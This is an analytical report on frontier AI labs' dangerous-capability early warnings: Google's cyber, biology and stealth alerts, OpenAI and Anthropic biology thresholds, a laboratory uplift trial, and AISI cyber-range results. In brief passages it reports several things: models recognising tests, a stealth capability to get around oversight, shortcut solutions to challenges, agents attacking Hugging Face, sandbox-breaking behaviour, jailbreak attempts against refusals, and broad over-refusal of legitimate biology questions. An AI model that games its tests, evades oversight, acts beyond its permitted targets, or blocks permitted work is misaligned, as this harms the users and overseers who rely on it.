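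This result is theoretical, and they acknowledge that the sensitivity of real tests will usually be hard to measure accurately. They also assume that tests never overstate danger, which is optimistic because real evaluators have to deal with false alarms.

### Cyber alerts from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google's cyber alert has the longest public history. To prepare its tests, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. Specialists estimated what each phase of an attack had cost and how much of the work AI might take over. Google and an outside company then built 50 challenges covering skills that attackers need, 12 of them hard enough to challenge experienced professionals. A model gets between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and needs to succeed only once.

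In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro became the first model to reach the alert. The public had to wait for the safety results. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that the model still had no model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, although the company had promised at the Seoul summit to publish such information. The card Google later published was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called its safety information "meager" on X. According to Fortune, Google denied breaking its commitments and said a fuller technical report would come with the final version.

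Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) gives much more detail. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved six. The 11 include two that Gemini 3 Pro solved through unintended shortcuts, which Google's experts counted because they judged that it could probably have solved both properly.

By then the 12 challenges were nearly saturated. Google had expected this and already commissioned a harder set, much as Bova and colleagues recommend. Most of the old challenges presented a single obstacle, such as writing code to exploit a known vulnerability, while the 13 new ones simulated complete attacks with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the new challenges, and Google concluded that the model was above the alert threshold but below the critical level. It said it would keep safeguards in place as a precaution.

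Because only complete attacks counted, the zero doesn't show how close the model came. Google described the results as preliminary and did not report how many stages the model completed. Progress by stage, or a measure like Phuong's count of human help, would have better shown how much of the buffer was left. The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026, also reached the alert level but not the critical level, according to a summary in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

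### The biology alert that went away

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose model card dates from August 2025, reached the alert thresholds for cyberattack and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google at first could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it had not.

Three months later, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold. The newer model scored significantly higher on the biology benchmark LAB-Bench, with a notable gain over Deep Think in questions on cloning, and about the same on a test of solving problems in virology experiments. But the framework had changed in between. In September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to concentrate on the most critical threats. Google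 says that the new version measures likely real-world harm more directly, while the old one focused mainly on capability.

Google had some grounds for its conclusion. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro saved time for technically trained people but gave little help to those with less training, and sometimes hindered them. The first alert may have been false, or the revision may have made the alert too insensitive. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the framework does not specify what test result would trigger an alert. Google kept its safeguards on in any case, which limited the damage a mistake could do.

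### Gemini 4 Argon

Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, and published the 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October. In the executive summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, thezvi, Google describes a significant step up in capability in the areas the framework covers. Google wrote that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds". The summary names the critical levels for cyberattack and biological weapons, and a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which is the model's ability to get around basic oversight and use knowledge of its own circumstances.

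The word "approaching" makes this warning hard to interpret. In the Gemini 3 report, Google had said that if it could not rule out that a model had reached a critical level, it would label the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and apply safeguards accordingly. A model that may be approaching a level sounds more like one that has crossed an alert threshold. The difference matters because the framework calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, only when a model reaches a critical level. Mowshowitz found the report's presentation of its thresholds "sloppy and confusing".

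In November 2025, Google already had a critical level for stealth, defined almost the same way as the current one, in a part of its framework that it called exploratory. Gemini 3 Pro was below it, solving three of 11 situational-awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. In April 2026 Google turned this into a tracked level, for significant rather than severe harm, and six months later it could no longer rule out that a model was close to it. Argon also recognises tests much more often than earlier models did, so any reassuring result in this area is less certain. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, though AI was automating some parts of it.

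Google's main response was to restrict access. The first outside users were cybersecurity defenders in its Fairwind programme. They and Google's own teams were to get a version without cyber safeguards, so protection depended on who the users were. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that Google wanted to strengthen its defences against misuse and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) before a wider release. Google also planned better monitoring for misaligned behaviour and more secure test environments. The October report adds that Google had built a system to monitor and respond to the actions of its AI agents.

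Google DeepMind's list *Model cards* dates the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro to June 2025 and the one for Argon to October 13, 2026. The first cyber alert therefore came at least 15 months before the statement that a model might be approaching the critical level. That is longer than the notice in any row of the table above, and Google used part of the time to build harder tests. But the comparison with the table is only rough, because Google revised the framework twice in that period. Also, if "approaching" only means that Argon had crossed the alert threshold again, the critical level may still have been some way off.

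### Criticism of the framework

An alert can only go off for a danger that the tests look for. Google does not show in its framework that its early warning evaluations cover all the important routes to a critical level, or explain how it would know if they did not. For example, Google writes in the Gemini 3 report that the harder cyber challenges extended its coverage to all seven of the main types of attack it had identified, so the earlier set, on which it had based its conclusions about previous models, had left some out.

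Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, found related gaps across the industry. Their 2025 paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared 12 companies' frameworks with practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power and gave low scores overall. Most companies had made almost no commitment to look for previously unidentified risks. In version 3.1 of its framework, published after the assessment, Google says it continues to assess whether there are other areas of severe risk, but it describes no procedure for finding them.

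Stelling and colleagues also object to discretionary wording, because outsiders cannot check whether a company has kept a commitment to do something where "appropriate". They accept that some flexibility may be practical while the science is uncertain. But Google's lead time depends on parts of its framework that are flexible in this way. The company can choose whether to test more often when progress speeds up, and it can wait until a model reaches a critical level before deciding on specific safeguards. In the earlier arithmetic, the four months of building might then start after the buffer has run out.

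They also criticise companies for measuring risk relative to competitors, since this could lead the whole industry to lower its standards. Google's framework allows such comparisons. If another company has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google can count that as evidence that its own release adds little risk.

The framework also does not commit Google to telling anyone outside the company about an alert. Google aims to share information with governments when a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, which is much later than Apollo Research proposes. Under Google's rules, officials who need months to prepare could first learn of an alert from the model's safety report.

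## Biological weapons: warnings under uncertainty

OpenAI and Anthropic have a longer public record on biological weapons than Google, from a study of GPT-4 in January 2024 to a system card in November 2026. Both companies tightened their safeguards in that time, although neither had shown that its models could help a novice make a weapon.

### OpenAI's tripwire

OpenAI wanted a test that could serve as a "tripwire", a signal to be cautious and study a model more closely. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) measured whether GPT-4 gave people better access to dangerous information than the internet already did.

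The study included 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone did five written tasks of about 20 to 30 minutes each, one for each stage of an attack. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote the tasks and based each on a different agent and process, so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan. Graders marked the answers on a ten-point scale without knowing which participants had used GPT-4.

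Experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, and participants with GPT-4 were no faster. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

The study was too small to support a firmer conclusion. With 25 people in each arm, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.7 standard deviations or larger. OpenAI limited the number of participants partly because each would learn something about weapons. It also corrected for making many comparisons, which reduces spurious findings but makes real effects easier to miss. OpenAI noted that the accuracy result would have been statistically significant if it had tested total accuracy alone, and acknowledged that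 missing a real effect in this field could do far more harm than a false alarm.

The comparison between experts and students is also hard to interpret. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals, which may partly explain their smaller gain. Neither version could browse the web or use other tools.

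Even with a larger study, OpenAI would have had no threshold for raising an alarm, because it had not decided how large a gain would be dangerous. Nobody knows how a gain of 0.88 points on a written task relates to the chance of an attack. OpenAI also counted the participants who scored at least 8 out of 10. More participants reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, but these differences were not statistically significant either. OpenAI also found that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected. Since bioterrorism is nevertheless rare, this suggested that most would-be attackers are held back mainly by a lack of laboratory skill and access, which the study did not test.

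### Precaution in 2025

Sixteen months later, in May 2025, Anthropic acted without a conclusive result. It released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections stricter than any it had applied to earlier models. They include filters against dangerous requests and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic designed ASL-3 for models that could substantially help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction.

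Anthropic's *System card* (2025) on Opus 4 describes expert red-teaming, several automated tests, and trials of how much the model helped people plan. The company could not rule out that the model had reached the ASL-3 level. According to a press report reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said Opus 4 advised novices more effectively than earlier models in internal tests.

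OpenAI gave the public some notice. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the company expected some successors of o3, its reasoning model at the time, to reach the High level in biology. OpenAI wrote in a post that it would not be acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding what level of safeguards was sufficient. About four weeks after the Fortune report, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. The company treated it as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

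In 2025, both companies began adding safeguards when tests could not rule out a dangerous capability. For the release of GPT-4, OpenAI had required only that testers not find one. Because the developers controlled the safeguards, they could have them running on the day of release. The warnings were much less useful to governments and health services, because OpenAI gave about a month's notice without test results, and Anthropic announced its safeguards along with the model.

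### Why test scores could not settle the question

Developers could no longer rule out the danger because models had become too good at the question sets used to test for it. For example, human experts average 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical virology questions, many with images. Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 58%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. A model so far above the experts has long passed the point where its score could help rule out the danger. This is true even though the test is not saturated in the ordinary sense, since 58% leaves plenty of room for improvement.

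The test has also become a poor way to rank the best models. When Anthropic updated the software that runs it, Mythos 5's score rose from 56% to 59% and the score of another model, Opus 5, fell from 59% to 55%, which reversed their order. Anthropic considers such small differences unimportant.

Harder automated tests have problems too. Mythos 5.1 scored 81% and 87% on two long virology tasks, above the 80% that Anthropic had set as the mark of notable capability. Anthropic plans to drop a third test, which measures whether models can get past the safety checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten targets, but this offers limited reassurance because the automatic marking can reject designs that might work and accept others that would not.

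A high score doesn't establish uplift either. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) explains that experts write the test questions, using the right technical terms and including the facts that matter. A novice has to know what to ask and recognise when an answer is wrong. Someone whose cell culture is dying may not notice that the cells look unhealthy, and so may never ask a model about them, even if the model could answer an exam question about the same problem.

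### The laboratory trial

Hong and Kleinman's team at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, tested the hands-on part directly in the laboratory study whose null result CSIS reported. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

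Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked for four hours a day on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless kind used in gene therapy. Participants had an equipped laboratory and a list of goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The models ran without safety filters, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

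The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial therefore could not rule out that the models cut the success rate by about three-quarters, or that they multiplied it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had chosen the trial's size expecting many more people to finish, and the experts and superforecasters they surveyed had also overestimated how many would.

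| Completing the three core tasks | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Experts have tended to underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks, but here forecasters overestimated how much models with good scores would help beginners do laboratory work.

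Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. Participants with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The researchers divided the four tasks after the first into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of people with models than without completed the step.

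After the trial, the researchers combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. They estimated that having AI models multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), which would raise a success rate of 20% to about 28%. The probability of any improvement was about 86%. This estimate uses more of the data than the main comparison, but the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis. It also applies to success on a single task, not to completing the whole sequence.

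How participants used the models may partly explain the modest effect. The models often gave wrong answers in the DNA assembly task, and beginners struggled to get accurate ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because techniques such as keeping cells free of contamination are easier to learn by watching. Four in ten people with models never uploaded an image. But those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have changed the outcome much. A determined attacker might still get more out of a model than students with four hours of training did.

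The trial's results quickly become outdated as a measure of current risk. Participants used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, about six months after the last session. They caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since models, tools and users' skills have been improving. However, the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

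### Early, false or untestable

Participants could use Claude Opus 4, among other models, so the trial is the closest thing to a direct check on Anthropic's May 2025 warning. If that warning meant that Opus 4 would make a large difference to beginners' laboratory work, the trial gives reason to doubt it. But the ASL-3 threshold also covers planning, and the other biology study that CSIS describes found a large benefit there. A model could therefore remove the obstacle of planning and still leave most of the difficulty of laboratory work.

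The trial also cannot rule out a substantial effect in the laboratory. If the uncertainty in the estimate of 1.42 is log-normal, its interval implies a roughly one in eight chance that models at least doubled the success rate on a typical task. If a doubling is considered dangerous, then by the earlier comparison of losses, safeguards would be worthwhile at that probability as long as a miss is more than seven times as bad as a false alarm. A great many people would accept that a miss is that much worse when the risk is a pandemic. Anthropic's precaution was therefore reasonable even if the warning later turns out to have been false.

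Some evidence suggests that the warning was early. In April 2026, less than 11 months after Opus 4, Anthropic released a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. *Section 2*, a summary of that card, reports that the model probably crossed the threshold for helping people with basic training make known weapons. If so, the 2025 safeguards were in place well before they were needed.

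This evidence is weak, though, because the same company made both judgements and had no laboratory trial of the newer model. Anthropic's later findings do not confirm the warning either. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether a model had crossed this threshold. It treated Mythos 5.1 as having crossed it because the model was generally more capable than earlier models it had already treated this way. Anthropic can keep extending a precaution it adopted in 2025 to new models in this way without anyone finding out whether it was necessary in the first place.

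A better test is possible for the laboratory part of the threshold. At the success rate in Hong's internet group, a trial would need roughly 900 people to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. That would be expensive, and the models would be out of date by the time the results appeared. Nobody can ethically test the rest of the threshold, which concerns real weapons, so it will probably never be clear whether the 2025 warnings were right.

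### From known weapons to new ones

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons risk. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind, so that a well-resourced team could do such work without recruiting one.

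CB-2 used to focus on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic called the change in wording a clarification and described it in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated May 28. Twelve days later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still judged that the model fell short of CB-2, though much less clearly than earlier models. That judgment would have been harder to justify under a definition based on significant help than under one based on replacing a world-class specialist.

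The evidence on Mythos 5.1 is mixed. In one automated test, the model had to work out from a small set of measurements why some RNA sequences scored higher than others, then design better ones. Its average design score was above the 75th percentile of 57 people from the top of the US labour market in this field, and its predictions were above the 90th percentile. In another test, it was better than a standard specialised tool at predicting which altered shells of a harmless gene-therapy virus would assemble correctly. Anthropic describes both tests as early indicators of skills that are necessary but not sufficient for CB-2.

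Another exercise matched the wording of the threshold more closely. Frontier Design Group, an outside firm, gave five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and the other three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model.

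Taken alone, this suggests that a model can replace much specialist knowledge. However, there were only five teams, none of them worked without a model, and nobody carried out the plans. Specialists also noticed a technical trade-off that the model had omitted.

Anthropic based its verdict mainly on human experts' tests of the model. The biologists gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Of three chemists, two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero. No expert has yet given any model a 4, the score for insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The reviewers reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, kept returning to the same design, and offered optimistic plans until someone challenged them. It almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misrepresented the cited papers' findings.

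These are specific reasons to think that the model lacks CB-2 capabilities, so the verdict is better supported than one based on a single low score. But few experts took part, and they mostly used an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic suspects that the model's weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that version than in the released one. Anthropic found similar problems in the released model and kept its conclusion, but with modestly less confidence.

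### The missing trigger for CB-2

Anthropic released the next version in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

Anthropic again concluded that the model was below CB-2. Its system card, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz on thezvi, describes a planning exercise about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report to date had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated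 how original its ideas were.

Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but objected that Anthropic had not explained what result would have led to a different one. Scores rise with each model, and the company then decides whether the increase is enough. He expected that some model would eventually make a decisive advance, or that someone would find a way around the usual weaknesses, and he was not convinced that this method would detect either in advance.

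Anthropic sets marks for notable capability in its automated tests, but passing them has no fixed consequence for CB-2. On the RNA test, the first mark is the 75th percentile of the human participants, and the second is the best participant's score. Mythos 5.1 passed the first, and one of its eight attempts at the prediction task beat the best participant. Anthropic regards such skills as insufficient for CB-2, so even a perfect score would leave the decision to expert judgement.

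An article on gentic.news argues that this creates a bias towards "not crossed", because it is hard to show that a model has reached a threshold that is hard to measure. It proposes intermediate warning levels, so that evidence short of the full capability would still call for a response. The comparison with CB-1 supports this argument. Anthropic treats doubt about CB-1 as a reason to assume that a model has crossed it, but for CB-2 it weighs the evidence and decides that the model has not, even when it describes the judgement as uncertain.

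Anthropic has been more cautious than the label suggests. From Mythos 5 onwards, it has restricted a wider range of biology research than it does for Opus 5, even though it has placed none of these models at CB-2. This reduces the harm a wrong verdict could do, but also hinders some legitimate users. When Fable 5 came out in June, Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi) that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to a weaker model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, although it blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

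The planning exercises already produce figures that could serve as intermediate levels. Before testing its next model, Anthropic could announce, for instance, that an estimate of 30 working days saved or a feasibility score of 6 would lead to an outside review. The numbers would be partly arbitrary, and one exercise may not be comparable with the next. But outsiders would know in advance what would count as a warning. They could not know this in 2024 and still cannot for CB-2.

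## Cyberattack capability

Evaluators can test a model's hacking skills more directly than its usefulness for biological weapons, because the model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network without harming anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber skills since 2023, and for most of that time could compare each new model with a long series of earlier ones. Even so, models improved faster in 2026 than AISI had estimated.

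### What AISI measures

AISI's main set of tasks requires a model to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. Each task's length is the estimated time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It uses a model's results on the whole set to calculate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it would complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This means the model would complete 80% of tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resembled the ones in the set.

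Each model can process only 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task. The limit makes old and new models comparable, but the results understate what the new ones can do. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them.

These tasks mostly test one skill at a time, while a real attacker has to combine many. AISI first adapted public hacking puzzles, then began building its own networks because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, as Ghanem explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025). One of these networks, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends, and is not penalized for setting off alarms.

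### Two estimates overtaken

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model would have kept the second estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. An alert set at a quarter of a dangerous time horizon would give 16 months' notice at the first rate and about nine at the second.

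Two new models then performed well above both trends. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. Each task would take an expert an estimated eight hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and also solved the sixth when AISI removed the token limit.

Mythos Preview seems to have passed a horizon of eight hours by May 2026, earlier than a rough extrapolation from Sonnet 4.5 would suggest. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025 with a horizon of 16 minutes. That horizon would reach eight hours around the start of 2029 if it doubled every eight months, or around September 2027 if it doubled every 4.7 months. This comparison may exaggerate the speed-up, because Sonnet 4.5 was not necessarily the best model of its time at these tasks. Six tasks are also a very small sample, since a model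 that could solve only 80% of tasks of this length would have about a one in four chance of solving all six.

AISI could not determine how far beyond eight hours the new models' horizons extended, because its longest task takes 12 hours. It also did not know whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI had never presented its curve as a prediction. But the February estimate was internal, and by the time AISI published it in May, the two models had already exceeded it.

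Progress was easier to follow on The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten.

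With so few attempts, chance alone could explain the difference between three and six. However, the newer version also completed AISI's other network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which the earlier version had been unable to do. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on a site with industrial control systems. A developer can therefore raise a model's capability noticeably between two tests without releasing a new product.

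Counting completed steps gave more warning than counting complete attacks would have, as Schaeffer and colleagues' work on all-or-nothing scoring suggests. No model before Mythos Preview completed the attack, although Opus 4.6 was getting halfway. If all 32 steps had the same independent chance of success, raising that chance from about 96.3% to 98.4% would double the rate of complete attacks from 30% to 60%.

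### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. According to Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, the company suggested that the model was too dangerous to release. Anthropic announced the model together with Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival AI laboratories and other companies.

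People disagreed about whether the danger was real, and governments wanted someone independent to check. *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, notes that AISI had early access to Mythos Preview and could compare it with earlier systems on the same tests. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because its simulated networks had no active defenders.

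That second finding was easy to misread. AISI had not tested the model on any hardened networks, meaning ones with strong protections, but Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model could not reliably attack them.

Anthropic nevertheless acted on this warning in time: it noticed the capability before release and held the model back. A government institute confirmed a large part of the concern within weeks, so this warning, unlike the biology warnings of 2025, did not depend only on the developer's judgement.

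However, the restriction gave defenders only a limited head start. Within about a month, GPT-5.5 had matched the first version's three complete attacks in ten attempts, so the benefit depended on how defenders used that time. In May, AISI wrote that defenders had reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models, but it did not say how much of this was due to Glasswing.

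Other companies have since adopted similar arrangements. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve their most cyber-capable versions for vetted users. As a result, ordinary customers get less capability than the companies know their models have.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI uses two levels for cyber capability. A model at the High level could eventually help with work ranging from complex intrusions to exploits for zero-days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Zero-days are flaws that a software maker does not yet know about.

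OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two ways a model can reach Critical. It can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well.

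| Date | Model | OpenAI's judgement | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 10, 2025 | Future models | Might reach High | Planning for each new model as if it could reach High |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, as a precaution | Safeguards for a High model |
| August 7, 2026 | Astra, in development | Could not rule out Critical | Stricter security and a pause in some internal work |
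| September 1, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Advanced cyber functions for a small group only |
| November 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Critical | Stricter default limits and narrower special access |

OpenAI gave eight weeks' notice before it first applied the High level. In December 2025, it disclosed that scores on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). Scores in this range are on the steep part of the S-shaped curve that Ruan and colleagues fitted, where a modest improvement in general capability can raise scores a lot. OpenAI still rated the next Codex model below High, although its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* calls the model very capable in cybersecurity.

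As safeguards for High capability, OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, uses automatic classifiers to catch what gets through, and looks for misuse afterwards. OpenAI first applied these safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and a month later to a general-purpose model, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

The move to Critical took about seven months and came with less notice. After a few days of tests in early August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and announced this the next day. It paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet its new security requirements, so at least some work had been going on without them. This is an example of the late detection that Bova and colleagues describe, since OpenAI tightened its security only after its tests had shown that Astra might be at Critical.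 It had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the final decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known vulnerabilities. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious browser vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026. Astra should not have seen these, since its knowledge cutoff is in April. On this test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and exploited two unknown vulnerabilities. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found and exploited new flaws in both.

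This is strong evidence of the skill, but the definition refers to "many" systems without giving a number, so OpenAI had to judge how far success on a few targets would carry over to others. If it misjudged this, it erred on the side of caution.

Astra's release began on September 3, less than four weeks after the first public statement. OpenAI had delayed parts of the work until it considered its protections sufficient. The notice was therefore enough for OpenAI's own purposes, but it gave hospitals and power companies very little time to prepare.

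The public version of Astra can review code for security problems but refuses tasks such as writing a demonstration exploit, according to *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* (The Indian Express). In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would work about 59% of the time, so the classifiers and account monitoring still matter.

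OpenAI has since widened access in some ways and tightened it in others. On November 5 it introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model that helps trusted defenders find and fix vulnerabilities. Twelve days later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol with tighter limits. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz on thezvi, OpenAI restricts the version with fewer cyber refusals to a smaller, separately approved group called Daybreak Red. OpenAI changed both models' refusal limits because early tests had found them easier to trick than GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that they are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work, so the limits also hinder legitimate researchers.

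It is less clear how much more dangerous GPT-6.2 Astra is than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In an internal test on the browser vulnerabilities from June to August, it succeeded in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, but its training data may include information about those vulnerabilities unless OpenAI kept it out. Tests by Irregular, an outside security firm, showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. In those tests, no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

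Sol's result may matter more for misuse because it scored 50.5% on the browser test, nearly as high as Astra, at a quarter of the price per token. A model at OpenAI's highest level had become much cheaper to run within 11 weeks. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI has no level above Critical. OpenAI therefore cannot use its cyber capability levels to warn of further increases in capability.

### Zero Energy

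After Mythos Preview, AISI needed networks with real defences. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) for five months to build Zero Energy, a simulated network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The network has stronger protections than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way to take it over. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

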